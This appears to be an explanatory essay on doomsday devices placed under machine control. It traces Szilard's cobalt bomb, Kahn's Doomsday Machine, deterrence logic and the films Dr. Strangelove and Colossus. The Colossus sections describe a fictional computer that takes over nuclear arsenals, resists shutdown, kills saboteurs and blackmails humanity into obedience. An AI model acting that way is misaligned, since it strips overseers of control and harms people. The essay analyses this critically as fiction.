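# Machines with a doomsday device: the stories and the public fear of them

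## What a doomsday device is, and why anyone would give it to a machine

A doomsday device is a weapon meant to kill all or most people on Earth, wherever it goes off. The best-known design is the cobalt bomb, a hydrogen bomb with a casing of cobalt that the explosion turns into long-lived radioactive fallout. Since the 1950s, novelists, film-makers and game designers have put such bombs, or whole nuclear arsenals, under the control of a computer. People who discuss these stories tend to claim that the stories express a fear the public already had, and that they change what people and governments believe and do.

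Storytellers did not have to invent the doomsday bomb or the idea of connecting it to a computer. The physicist Leo Szilard described the bomb on American radio in 1950, and the military strategist Herman Kahn described a world-destroying weapon connected to a computer in a 1960 book. Neither man wanted his device to be built.

### Szilard's broadcast

In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a far larger reaction in heavy hydrogen. On 26 February four scientists discussed the decision on the University of Chicago Round Table, which NBC broadcast nationally. The university printed the conversation between Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950) as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*.

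Hans Bethe, who had directed theoretical physics at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, warned that neutrons from hydrogen bombs would make radioactive carbon-14 in the air, and that enough bombs might make life impossible. Szilard agreed, but thought it would take a very large number. He described a more direct method. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a bomb-maker could build a suitable element into the bomb to absorb them. Szilard assumed one that would "live for five years", drift round the world and settle as dust. He calculated that about 50 tons of neutrons would be plenty to kill everybody, and that producing them would require burning about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen.

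He did not name the element on air, but he named cobalt in a footnote when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) published the text in April. He also acknowledged there that much of the hydrogen might fail to burn. Even if 10,000 tons were needed, he thought, a country like the United States could accumulate that much in ten years without appreciable strain on its economy.

Szilard himself asked who would want to kill everyone on Earth. In answer, he imagined that the United States was about to win a ten-year war against Russia, and the Russians announced that they would detonate their bombs and kill everybody unless the Americans halted. He did not think the Americans could go on. Harrison Brown, a chemist who was chairing the discussion, asked whether any nation would do it rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he did not know, but either side might threaten it, "and who will take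 the risk then not to take that threat seriously?"

Brown also concluded that killing everyone in the world would be easier than killing only some people, which he called ironical, and Szilard agreed. Killing everyone would take more bombs, but nobody would have to steer the dust. To kill the people of a single country, somebody would have to steer it there, and nobody yet knew whether the winds would allow that.

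David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four within days. He spoke of a "new cult of doom", complained that they had offered ideas the Russians might not have thought of, and said that such talk spread only hopelessness. Szilard replied in the *New York Herald Tribune* that neither the President nor the Commission had explained to Americans what the decision to build hydrogen bombs involved. He saw no use in scaring people for its own sake, but he opposed keeping a house fire secret for fear of alarming the occupants. He had meant the cobalt bomb as a warning about where the arms race led, and he never proposed that anyone make one.

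### Why cobalt

The process that Szilard had in mind runs as follows.

1. The burning hydrogen releases neutrons, which fly out into the casing.
2. A nucleus of ordinary cobalt, cobalt-59, captures a neutron and becomes cobalt-60, which is unstable.
3. The explosion vaporises the casing and carries it upwards. The vapour condenses into fine dust, and winds spread the dust before it settles.
4. Each cobalt-60 nucleus sooner or later turns into nickel-60, giving off an electron and two gamma rays. Gamma rays penetrate flesh and ordinary walls, so the dust can kill people who never touch or swallow it.

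The quantities are small compared with the claimed effect. A cobalt nucleus weighs about 59 times as much as a neutron, so absorbing fifty tons of neutrons would take about 3,000 tons of cobalt. Spread evenly over the planet, the resulting cobalt-60 would come to about six grams per square kilometre.

Cobalt's advantage for this purpose lies in its half-life, the time in which half of any quantity decays. For cobalt-60 this is about 5.27 years. If N₀ is the amount at the start and t the time in years, the amount left is

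N(t) = N₀ × (1/2)^(t / 5.27)

After ten years, or about 1.90 half-lives, about 27% of the cobalt-60 remains. After fifty years, or about 9.49 half-lives, about 0.14% remains.

Szilard estimated in a footnote that a person exposed to evenly spread fallout would receive a total of about 10,000 r (roentgens, then the unit of radiation exposure) by the time the cobalt had decayed. He took 1,000 r to be lethal if received quickly, and said that a lethal dose spread over years would have to be larger. The remaining dose falls in proportion to the remaining cobalt, so someone who left a perfect shelter after ten years would still receive about 2,700 r, compared with about 14 r after fifty years.

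If the half-life were much shorter than cobalt-60's, people could shelter in a cellar until the fallout decayed. Sodium-24 is intensely radioactive, but its half-life is 15 hours, so less than a five-millionth of it would remain after two weeks. It would also decay before it had travelled far. If the half-life were much longer, the same number of atoms would release their radiation more slowly, making it weaker. Carbon-14, the isotope that worried Bethe, has a half-life of well over 5,000 years, and atom for atom it decays about a thousand times more slowly than cobalt-60. Cobalt-60's half-life of some five years is long enough for the fallout to outlast most people's stored food, and short enough for the radiation to kill. The Future of Life Institute's *Dr. Strangelove is back*, a physics professor's post about the bomb, adds that this half-life also gives the fallout ample time to spread.

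### Arnold's check

Szilard's calculation depended on the dust spreading evenly. The Bulletin asked James R. Arnold, of the University of Chicago, to examine the claim, and published his findings in the autumn of 1950. According to a newspaper summary, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, Arnold thought it might be possible to make a bomb that would kill nearly everyone, in perhaps five or ten years and at a minimum cost of between $4 billion and $40 billion. He considered cobalt the only practical element. He saw no immediate danger, because the work would be so difficult, and he doubted that the bomb would kill everyone, but the headline left out these reservations.

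The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950), commenting on a *New York Times* article about the dispute, reported Arnold's reason, which was that the explosion would leave some areas relatively uncontaminated. By Szilard's own numbers, a region that received a tenth of the average fallout would get about 1,000 r over several decades, and he held that this much radiation is certain to kill only when it arrives quickly. Other regions would get more than the average. So it seems possible that a cobalt bomb would kill most of humanity, but doubtful that it would kill everyone. W. H. Clark, a physicist, returned to the subject in the Bulletin in 1961. Time reported his view that both superpowers could already build near-doomsday bombs, simply and at no great expense, but he too thought that enough people might find refuge to begin again.

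No country is publicly known to have built a "salted" bomb, the general name for a nuclear weapon with added material of this kind. Britain put a little cobalt into a one-kiloton test device at Maralinga, Australia, in 1957 as a tracer for measuring the explosion, and did not repeat the experiment. A Future of Life Institute post suggests that Russia might be building a cobalt bomb, but only as a suspicion.

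The reactions of 1950 are early but mixed evidence about public fear. Within two weeks of the broadcast, Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that responsible scientists now feared public hysteria over exaggerated accounts of the bomb. In May the physicist Robert Bacher, in Engineering and Science Monthly's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), complained of very frightening statements about events too improbable to deserve serious consideration yet. In October the Crimson's columnist was horrified instead by how calmly the *Times* could discuss the death of the human race on its science page, as a matter of costs and industrial capacity. None of these writers had measured what the public felt, but their articles show that educated Americans were arguing about the end of the world, and about whether it was right to frighten people with it, well before the films came out.

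### How a threat works

Brown asked Szilard whether anybody would really use the bomb, and that question helps explain why someone might give it to a machine. Strategists use a few terms for this problem, which can be explained with the example of a blocked driveway.

A man keeps parking across his neighbour's drive. She tells him that if he does it again, she will have the car towed. This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. One evening she finds the car there again and tells him to move it by six o'clock or she will have it towed. This second threat is compellence, which means forcing someone to act, or to undo an act, by threatening punishment. Compellence is usually harder, because he has to back down in front of the whole street.

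He may not believe her. If she has his car towed, she will have to pay a fee and face years of bad blood, so at six o'clock she might prefer to let the matter drop. He knows this, so her threat has little credibility, which is the extent to which its target believes she will carry it out. She can make it credible by tying her hands, that is, by giving up the power to back down. She signs a contract with a firm that patrols the street and tows any car it finds across her drive without phoning her first, and she accepts a ruinous penalty for cancelling. She puts up a sign so that he knows. He can no longer count on her reluctance. But the following week her sister stops there for five minutes with a sick child in the back seat, and the firm tows that car too.

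Szilard's imagined ultimatum is closer to compellence, because the Russians in his story are stopping an army already advancing. It has the neighbour's weakness in an extreme form, because the people making the threat would die if they carried it out, which gives others reason to doubt that they would. Szilard thought the size of the harm would make up for this doubt, but handing the decision to a machine is a way to remove it.

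### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He described his machine in a chapter of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He asked readers to assume that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet down, out of an enemy's reach, and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. The price falls within Arnold's range, though Kahn gave few technical details. Daniel Ellsberg, a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, recalled in a text published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that Kahn believed he could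 design such a device and have it ready within ten years.

Kahn called the machine hypothetical and almost a caricature. The magazine's editors say he was caricaturing an orthodox view that any nuclear war would be total, instant and unstoppable. Planners who believed that, and cared only about making the threat work, should have wanted this weapon.

Kahn measured it against six qualities of a good deterrent, listed from his book by the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he later founded: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine is plainly frightening. It is inexorable because no official can lose his nerve at the last moment, and persuasive because an enemy can easily understand the rule. Kahn could treat its $10 billion price as cheap compared with the forces it might replace. In a fuller version of the passage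 on the quotation site QuoteWise, he credits the machine with minimizing the probability of accidents and miscalculations, presumably because everyone would take such care not to provoke it. Yet he also names coding errors, just one of which could set the machine off, as "an important technical consideration".

Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because it cannot be controlled. Deterrence can fail, so a planner has to ask what happens then, and the failure of this machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Without the computer, leaders could decide for themselves whether to fire, but Kahn doubted that the United States or NATO would pay billions of dollars to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He also thought that building the machine might provoke an opponent more than anything short of an attack. He had worried that some colonel would try to order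 one, and was surprised when the officials he described it to unanimously rejected it.

A second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, was meant to deter more than a direct attack. The Americans would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, supply the computer with everything it needed to follow world affairs, and announce that the machine would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn thought the Soviets would rush to build their own machine with their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having such a machine.

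He rejected the machine partly because he expected both superpowers to refuse it, since each had too much to lose. Neither has built the full device, but the Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation.

### Four parts for a machine

Kahn's computer has one job, which is to carry out a threat that people have made. Fiction writers have given machines other jobs, four of which recur.

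An automatic trigger fires when set conditions are met, with no further human decision. The best-known example is the bomb in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and the bomb's name and concept come from Kahn. Such a machine has no purposes of its own. Its builders hope it will never fire, but that hope makes sense only if their enemies know it exists.

In *WarGames* (1983) the danger comes from a mistaken operator. This is a computer that controls weapons, or the warnings that would prompt people to launch them, and that takes something harmless for an attack. Nobody needs to have intended a threat, and a person who checks the facts in time can still prevent the disaster.

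In the blackmailer role, as in *Colossus*, the machine itself threatens to use the weapons it controls to force people to obey. This is compellence in the strict sense, so it requires living people who believe the threat. Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine comes close to this role, except that humans still write the rules.

Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator* (1984), tries to wipe out humanity. A machine with that goal has no demands to make, so it gains nothing from a credible threat, and a warning would only help its victims. People might still deter such a machine if they could threaten something it needs, but they could not stop it by offering to obey.

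## Dr. Strangelove: the bomb that sets itself off

The best-known automatic trigger in fiction goes back to a British thriller. Peter George, an RAF officer, was serving at an American air base in England when a B-47 bomber roared overhead and shook a coffee cup onto the floor. Somebody remarked that this was how the Third World War would start, and George wrote his novel in three weeks. Lindley (2009) tells the story in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, a teaching guide to the film Stanley Kubrick later made from the book. The novel came out in Britain in 1958 as *Two Hours to Doom*, under the pen name Peter Bryant, and its American title is *Red Alert*.

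### From the novel to the film

In the novel, a dying American general named Quinten sends a wing of B-52 bombers to attack the Soviet Union without orders. He uses a plan that lets a lower commander retaliate on his own if an enemy strike has already killed the government. The literary scholar Paul Brians, in *The Causes of Nuclear War*, thinks Quinten's arguments make a good deal of sense to anyone who agrees that America must destroy the Russians almost regardless of the consequences. But Quinten does not know that the Soviets have built a doomsday device, which they have not yet announced. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, treats the novel as one of the two most famous stories about the cobalt bomb, the weapon Szilard described on the radio in 1950.

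It is less clear who can set the device off. Brians says it will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the Soviet Union, but the plot does not quite fit that description. Near the end, with one damaged bomber still flying, the American President offers to let the Soviet Premier destroy Atlantic City, New Jersey, as compensation for whatever the bomber hits. The offer would be pointless if the first bomb on Soviet soil would end the world. So either a single bomb would not set the device off, or Soviet leaders still have some control over whether it fires. The bomber fails to destroy its target, through what Brians calls a fortunate accident, and both countries survive.

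Kubrick kept the rogue general, the plan, the bombers and the unannounced device, but worked with George and the satirist Terry Southern to turn the story into a comedy. In *Dr. Strangelove*, General Jack D. Ripper attacks because he believes that fluoride in drinking water is a communist plot. The Soviet ambassador, DeSadeski, tells President Muffley that if a bomber gets through, it will set off a Soviet doomsday machine. The machine is made of some fifty hydrogen bombs, each in the hundred-megaton range, with jackets of a substance called cobalt thorium G.

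Dr. Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, describes how such a machine would work. The bombs stay in the ground, so they can be any size. They are connected to a huge complex of computers, with an exact description of the circumstances in which they are to explode stored on tape. Strangelove mentions no sensors, but the computers would need some way to detect an attack, like the hundreds of sensors connected to Kahn's computer. The machine also explodes if anybody tries to disarm it. Soviet leaders therefore cannot prevent the explosion in exchange for an apology or a city, a possibility that the novel's plot leaves open.

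DeSadeski says the Soviets built the machine because they could not keep up with the cost of the arms race while their people wanted nylons and washing machines, and the machine cost a small fraction of one year's defence spending. The deciding factor was a report in the *New York Times* that the Americans were working on one too. Kahn had thought that building such a machine might badly provoke an opponent, and in the film a newspaper report of one is enough to provoke the Soviets. Strangelove had looked into the idea through a study by the "Bland corporation" and rejected it as impractical, reaching the same verdict as Kahn. The Soviets had therefore built their machine partly to match an American one that did not exist.

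The disaster depends on a good deal of bad luck. Ripper's deputy works out the recall code from the general's doodles, and thirty of the thirty-four bombers acknowledge it. The Soviets at first claim to have shot down the other four, but one is only damaged and has lost its radio. Muffley advises the Premier to put all his defences around that bomber's two assigned targets. But the bomber is leaking fuel, so its crew have picked a nearer target. They drop one bomb there, which sets off the machine as its builders intended.

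### Ninety-three years

When DeSadeski describes the fallout, the American general Turgidson objects that even the worst fallout drops to a safe level after two weeks. DeSadeski replies that cobalt thorium G has a half-life of 93 years and that its lethal cloud will circle the Earth for that long.

No such substance exists, and the figure is nowhere near that of real cobalt-60, whose half-life is 5.27 years. After 93 years, or about 17.6 half-lives, the fraction of cobalt-60 left would be

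(1/2)^(93 / 5.27) ≈ 0.000005

or about one part in 200,000. DeSadeski also confuses a half-life with the time a danger lasts. If cobalt thorium G did have a half-life of 93 years, half of it would still be there when he expects the cloud to be gone. Strangelove later proposes that a few hundred thousand people live in mineshafts for a hundred years, and they would come up to about 47% of the original amount.

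The long half-life would also make the fallout weaker. DeSadeski says the surface of the Earth will be "as dead as the moon" within ten months. By Szilard's estimate, evenly spread cobalt-60 would deliver 10,000 r in all, and a person in the open would receive about 1,040 r of this in the first ten months, close to the dose he considered lethal if it came quickly. The same number of atoms with a half-life of 93 years, and the same radiation from each, would deliver only about 62 r in that time. The Soviets would need some seventeen times as many atoms to kill as fast. DeSadeski's ten months therefore fits real cobalt-60 better than the film's invented version, whose longer half-life fits the century underground.

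The machine might not kill everyone, because some people could shelter in mineshafts. Arnold and Clark had raised the same doubt about cobalt bombs. Strangelove's plan depends on finding and supplying the mines in time, and nobody has prepared any. The generals immediately start worrying about a "mine shaft gap".

### Strangelove's argument

Muffley asks how the machine can be automatic and also impossible to switch off. Strangelove answers that it has to be both, but his brief explanation skips several steps.

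Strangelove defines deterrence as "the art of producing in the mind of the enemy... the fear to attack." A threat to end the world produces little fear if people can still decide not to carry it out, so the machine, like Kahn's, goes off without a human decision.

Automatic firing alone does not achieve this. If the Soviets had kept an off switch, an enemy could attack and then remind the surviving leaders that the end of the world would do them no good, giving them every reason to turn the machine off. The enemy might also capture or bribe whoever guarded the switch. A machine that explodes when anyone tampers with it rules this out, much as the ruinous penalty for cancelling the towing contract stops the neighbour from changing her mind. Strangelove calls the result terrifying, simple to understand, credible and convincing. Kahn wanted similar qualities in a deterrent, but he also wanted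 control, which Strangelove does not mention, and he rejected the machine because it lacked it.

Strangelove then asks DeSadeski why the Soviets did not tell the world about the machine, since keeping it secret defeats its whole purpose. DeSadeski explains that the Premier loves surprises and was going to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday. Until then, the Americans had no reason to fear a machine they had never heard of. An army can keep an ordinary weapon secret and still use it to win battles once a war begins, but a doomsday machine is useful only if the enemy knows about it beforehand. Brians argues in *The History of Nuclear War in Fiction* that nuclear deterrence in general requires a well-informed enemy, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone.

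Announcing the machine the week before probably would not have saved anyone. The device threatens the American government, which had no plan to attack. Ripper ordered the attack over fluoride, and he may not have weighed the consequences as deterrence requires. The novel's general would be easier to deter, because he was counting on his country surviving its first strike, and the device makes that strike suicidal.

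The Americans in the film had also given up some control over their own weapons. Turgidson explains that Plan R, the order Ripper abuses, was meant to stop the Soviets from hoping they could kill the President and escape retaliation. Lindley compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out the window. Another precaution makes the bombers' radios ignore any message without the right code, so that an enemy cannot send false orders. Lindley thinks each measure seems sensible by itself, but together they make Ripper's order nearly impossible to reverse. The attack he ordered then sets off the Soviet machine, which ends the world.

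Lindley finds it tremendously unrealistic that the Soviets programmed the machine to go off after a single explosion. Kahn's example used a threshold of five, which would have saved everybody in the film. It would also have weakened the threat, because an enemy who knew the number could drop four bombs without setting off the machine.

### When the machine would be worth having

Even if Strangelove is right that the machine makes an attack less likely, it could still be a bad bargain, because it may go off when nobody has chosen a war. A simple model shows what the bargain depends on. Let

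- a be the chance, in any one year, of a deliberate nuclear war without the machine;
- b be the smaller chance of such a war with the machine in place;
- f be the yearly chance that the machine goes off although no government has chosen a war;
- W be the loss from a nuclear war without the machine; and
- D be the greater loss if the machine goes off.

Without the machine, the average loss to expect each year is aW. With it, any deliberate war also sets off the machine, so the expected loss is (b + f)D, ignoring the small chance that both things happen in the same year. The machine therefore helps only if

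(b + f)D < aW

This example uses the invented values a = 2%, b = 0.5%, f = 1% and D = 10W. If only deaths count, D = 10W would mean that an ordinary nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity and the machine kills everyone.

- Without the machine: 0.02 × W = 0.02W a year.
- With the machine: (0.005 + 0.01) × 10W = 0.15W a year.

On these numbers, the machine makes the expected loss seven and a half times as large, even though it prevents three out of four deliberate wars. With accidents included, the yearly chance of a disaster falls from 2% to 1.5%, but each disaster is ten times worse. To break even, that chance (b + f) would have to fall to 0.2%, so even a machine that never fired by accident would have to prevent nine out of ten deliberate wars.

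Whether the machine is worth having therefore depends heavily on how much worse D is than W. With the same invented chances, it is worth having if D is less than about 1.33 times W. Someone who believes that any nuclear war would kill nearly everybody anyway will put D very close to W, and so will find the machine worth having. This is why Kahn could use it to caricature planners who thought that every nuclear war would be total. Someone who also counts the people who could have been born later will put D far above ten times W.

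The Premier was keeping the machine secret until Monday's announcement. A secret machine deters nobody, so b equals a in the model. The condition becomes (a + f)D < aW, which cannot be true when D is larger than W, so the machine could only do harm while it was secret.

Even a 1% yearly risk of an accident adds up. If the rate stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance that the machine will go off by accident within thirty years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over a hundred years it is about 63%. An ordinary weapon's owners can retire it when relations improve, but the film's machine explodes if anyone tries to dismantle it, so the Soviets could not end the risk even after making peace.

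In the film, a real bomb falls on the Soviet Union and the computers respond as programmed. So f has to include every unauthorised attack and misunderstanding that could set the machine off, as well as every fault in its wiring. Even with a flawless computer, the Soviets would have relied on the sanity of every American general who commanded a bomber wing.

### What usually starts the war

Brians's survey of well over 1,400 works of fiction about nuclear war and its aftermath helps show how typical this plot was. In most of them, he found, the war begins by accident or the author gives no cause. In Paul O. Williams's *The Dome in the Forest* (1981), the accident involves a meteor. In John Brunner's *The Brink* (1959), a Russian spacecraft comes down near an American missile site, bombers set out to retaliate, and an officer who sees the mistake calls them back. When a work does name a deliberate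 attacker, it is usually the Soviet Union, particularly in the late 1950s and early 1960s, with China a distant second.

Computer faults start some of these wars, though Brians says fewer than one might expect. He found it more common for a defence computer to become so intelligent that it takes control of humanity. Mad generals appear only occasionally, and he was surprised that writers had not taken the idea seriously more often. The closest thing he mentions to the film's machine is in Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959), where one side starts a war by accident and the other side's machines continue it automatically. So George and Kubrick combined the most common kind of cause, an accidental war, with a rogue general and an automatic device, both of which were unusual.

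Strangelove was also an unusual character for the time. Mad scientists had filled science fiction since its earliest days, but after Hiroshima the genre's writers generally made scientists the heroes and blamed politicians or soldiers for the coming war. Brians found one clear exception from those first years, a 1946 novel about atheist physicists that almost nobody read. Mad scientists did not return as a cause of nuclear war until Kubrick's film, and Brians notes that even there Ripper starts the war.

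Brians believes that the causes writers choose are among the best available signs of attitudes to nuclear war, because how likely people think a war is depends on how they imagine it starting. His evidence is limited, though. He doesn't count how many works use each cause, and he says that English-language publishers seldom brought out more than two dozen works about nuclear war in a year and that few people read most of them. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) is one of his rare examples of one that reached a broad audience.

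A writer may also choose an accident because it solves a problem in the plot. Brians thinks authors struggled to invent a believable situation in which using nuclear weapons was a rational decision. According to Lindley, Kubrick spent an afternoon with George and the strategist Thomas Schelling discussing how to make the film. They tried hard to start the war with missiles, which were becoming more important than bombers, but failed. Only bombers took long enough to reach their targets for the War Room scenes to happen. Schelling recalled that Kubrick also wanted to avoid insulting the Air Force, but could not get the war started without a psychopathic officer. Ripper and his B-52s therefore partly reflect the needs of the plot, not just what Americans feared most in 1964.

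### The reception in 1964

Columbia Pictures postponed the film's release from December 1963 to the end of January 1964 because of President Kennedy's assassination. The studio was unenthusiastic. Southern recalled that it described the film as a zany novelty that did not reflect its views. Some reviewers were offended. Bosley Crowther of the *New York Times* called it a sick joke and disliked its contempt for the whole defence establishment. But the New York film critics named Kubrick the year's best director, and the film received four Academy Award nominations, including best picture. It cost $1.8 million and took about $9 million in the United States.

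The Pentagon did not help with the production, so the designers had to work out the inside of a B-52 from a single photograph and the cockpit of an older bomber. The film opens with a notice giving the Air Force's position that its safeguards would prevent the events it depicts.

The ticket sales for *Dr. Strangelove* show that Americans were willing to see a comedy about the end of the world, but they do not measure how frightened the audience was before or after seeing it. *Fail Safe*, a serious film from the same studio about an accidental American attack on Moscow, opened eight months later to good reviews but sold poorly. If people had gone to *Dr. Strangelove* mainly because the subject frightened them, *Fail Safe* should have done better, though it may have suffered from coming second.

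Smith goes further in *Doomsday Men*, writing that Szilard's cobalt bomb spread fear around the world in the 1950s and that the public would soon see little difference between real scientists and Strangelove. This may well be true, but much of his evidence for the fear comes from films, novels and other popular media, so it cannot settle whether the stories expressed a fear the public already had.

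It is hard to find a decision about nuclear weapons that anyone made because of the film. Two measures that seem to respond to it actually came before it. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, and Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up their hotline, which used teletype machines rather than a telephone like Muffley's. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, but one of them had just crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board, and that is enough to explain the change.

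Somebody handed Schelling a copy of the novel on a flight in 1958, and it was the first detailed account he had seen of how someone might start a nuclear war. He bought around four dozen copies to give away and discussed the book in an article on accidental war for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kubrick read the article in the London *Observer*, which had reprinted it, and got in touch with George. Schelling liked the resulting film, but he thought it had partly lost one of the novel's themes, how hard it is to start a nuclear war.

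## Colossus: the computer that blackmails its makers

The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* can only explode or wait. A computer that controls an ordinary arsenal can fire one missile, keep the rest, and demand something in return for not firing the next. D. F. Jones, a British naval commander in the Second World War according to his publisher, Hachette Australia, used this idea in his first novel, *Colossus* (1966). Joseph Sargent's film of it, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), keeps most of the plot but changes several of the threats.

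### Why the government gives up control

In the novel, Charles Forbin designs Colossus to run America's nuclear weapons. The President tells the world that since eight o'clock that morning its defence "has been the responsibility of a machine" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, January 1967). He is glad to be rid of the burden. His government expects a logical computer without emotions to make fewer mistakes than a frightened man, and an enemy to take the computer's threats more seriously.

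That second hope depends on nobody being able to stop Colossus. In the film, the computer sits deep under the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat, so the Soviets cannot destroy it with a first strike or send an agent to disable it. Like the tamper-proof bomb in *Dr. Strangelove*, it would also retaliate even if a leader lost his nerve. But the same defenses keep out American engineers. By giving up its own power to stop Colossus, the government has made the computer's threats credible to itself as well as to everyone else.

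A secret off switch might solve this for as long as the Soviets did not know about it, since they would fear the machine just as much. In the novel, one of the senior scientists on the project is a Soviet spy, so the secret might not have lasted long.

Jones's Forbin has doubts from the beginning. When a colleague suggests that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else (Dellinger, 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*). The film largely drops these doubts. *Colossus*, an essay from the University of Southern California, describes the film's President as bizarrely complacent and objects that the story works only if both superpowers have given a computer irrevocable control of their missiles. The objection is fair, since the officials to whom Kahn described his doomsday machine all rejected it, and Jones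 needs two governments to accept something similar at almost the same time.

### The first ultimatum

As soon as Colossus is running, it reports that another system exists. The Soviets then announce their own version, Guardian. Colossus asks for a link to it, and both governments agree, the Americans partly because they hope to find out what Guardian can do. In the film, the two computers start with simple arithmetic such as 2 × 1 = 2 and soon exchange mathematics that no human can follow. The American and Soviet leaders, worried about military secrets, cut the link, and both computers demand that they restore it.

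This is compellence, and the demand is well chosen because it is easy to meet, takes minutes, and lets the computers detect at once whether anyone has met it. The leaders refuse anyway. Neither machine has ever fired a missile, and their builders meant them to fire only at an enemy.

Colossus then launches a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian launches one at Texas. In the novel, both computers refuse to shoot the missiles down until they have their link. The leaders give in and the computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, the leaders restore the link in time for Colossus to intercept the missile heading for an air force base in Texas, but too late to save a Siberian oil field and the town beside it.

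With a missile already in the air, the leaders no longer have to guess whether the computers will fire. They have to guess whether obeying will help. Let

- C be the cost of obeying;
- H be the harm threatened;
- p be the chance of suffering that harm after refusing; and
- q be the chance of suffering it even after obeying.

Obeying is the better choice if C + qH < pH, which is the same as

C < (p − q)H

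Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring the link counts as a loss of 10 and losing a city as a loss of 100. Before the launch, the leaders might put p at 5% and q at zero. The right-hand side is then 5, so they refuse. After the launch, they might put p at 95% and q at 10%, which gives 85, so they obey. But if they thought the city would probably be destroyed even if they obeyed, and put q at 90%, the right-hand side would be 5 again and they would have no reason to give in. A blackmailer therefore has to convince its victims both that it will carry out the punishment if they refuse and that it will stop it if they obey. In the film, Colossus slightly weakens the second belief when the Siberian town burns.

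The governments hide what has happened. The Americans say a missile veered off course in a test and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite. Unlike in *Dr. Strangelove*, this secrecy does not weaken the threat, because at this stage Colossus needs only a few leaders to believe the threat.

### Kuprin, the programmers and the false triggers

In the film, Forbin then secretly meets Kuprin, the designer of Guardian, in Europe to look for a way of regaining control. Colossus finds out, orders Forbin home and tells the Soviets to kill Kuprin or lose Moscow. Soviet agents shoot Kuprin. None of the early demands, including those for the telephone line and Kuprin's death, is worth losing a city to refuse. But each concession makes resistance harder, and by the end the humans have lost their self-government through a series of bargains that each looked sensible.

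Colossus now has Forbin watched day and night. He tells it that he needs privacy with a mistress. His colleague Cleo Markham plays the part and carries messages to the other scientists. *The Forbin Project*, a page from the film channel TCM, reproduces some of the haggling. Forbin asks for every night, Colossus replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants, and he comes down to four nights a week. The scene is comic, but it is also the only time a human negotiates successfully with the machine. Forbin succeeds because Colossus wants him alive and working and has to rely on him for facts about human needs.

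The scientists use this privacy to plan sabotage. They try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Colossus detects the attempt, has the responsible programmers shot, orders their bodies left outside for 24 hours, and names their replacements.

The other plan is better. Forbin reasons that Colossus's only power is its missiles, so technicians should secretly replace the triggers with fakes. In the model, this lowers p, because a threat to fire a dud is empty. The governments expect the work to take three years, and it has to stay secret because if Colossus learned it was losing its weapons, it could fire those that still worked. Then Colossus orders both countries to aim their missiles at the nations it does not yet control. This gives the technicians an excuse to open up the missiles, and they speed up the work.

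Colossus has been watching them. In the film it explodes two missiles in their silos, one in each country, and kills thousands. In the novel it sets off a warhead that the technicians have tampered with, then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Unlike the film's punishment, which falls on the places where people cheated, the novel's also kills a city full of people who knew nothing about the plan. The attack on Los Angeles shows every government that it cannot limit the risk to its own volunteers.

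### The final offer

In the film, Colossus gives up secrecy once it wants everyone on Earth to obey it, and it arranges a worldwide broadcast. By now it has announced that it and Guardian are one machine. It offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. It says it has killed thousands to prevent the deaths of millions, and predicts that people will defend it out of self-interest. Then it orders a larger computer complex on Crete, from which half a million people will have to move. In the novel the site is the Isle of Wight.

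The University of Sydney's *colossus 1970* (2022) connects the broadcast to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher. Hobbes argued that people can escape constant war only by submitting to a ruler strong enough to frighten them all, and that a promise made out of fear can still bind. Colossus is better able to frighten everyone than any king. Hobbes also thought that subjects owe obedience only while their ruler can protect them. Human rulers can lose that ability because they grow old, need allies and can be defeated in war, but Colossus has removed these usual ways for the bargain to end.

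Forbin answers that he will never love it. The film leaves him shouting "Never!", while the novel's last word is "Never?"

### What a machine has to lose

Unlike most human blackmailers, Colossus has no family, reputation or life that its victims can threaten in return. It was built to withstand every attack its builders thought an enemy could make, and SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as emotionless, so no one can frighten it. Its victims cannot deter it from carrying out a threat, and they have nothing to bargain with because it can demand whatever it wants from them.

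Still, Colossus has no hands, so it depends on people to shoot Kuprin, service the missiles and build the complex on Crete. A real arsenal would also decay without people to maintain it. American warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12.3 years, so an unattended supply would fall to about 57% of its original amount after ten years. If all the technicians stopped work, Colossus would eventually lose its power to threaten people.

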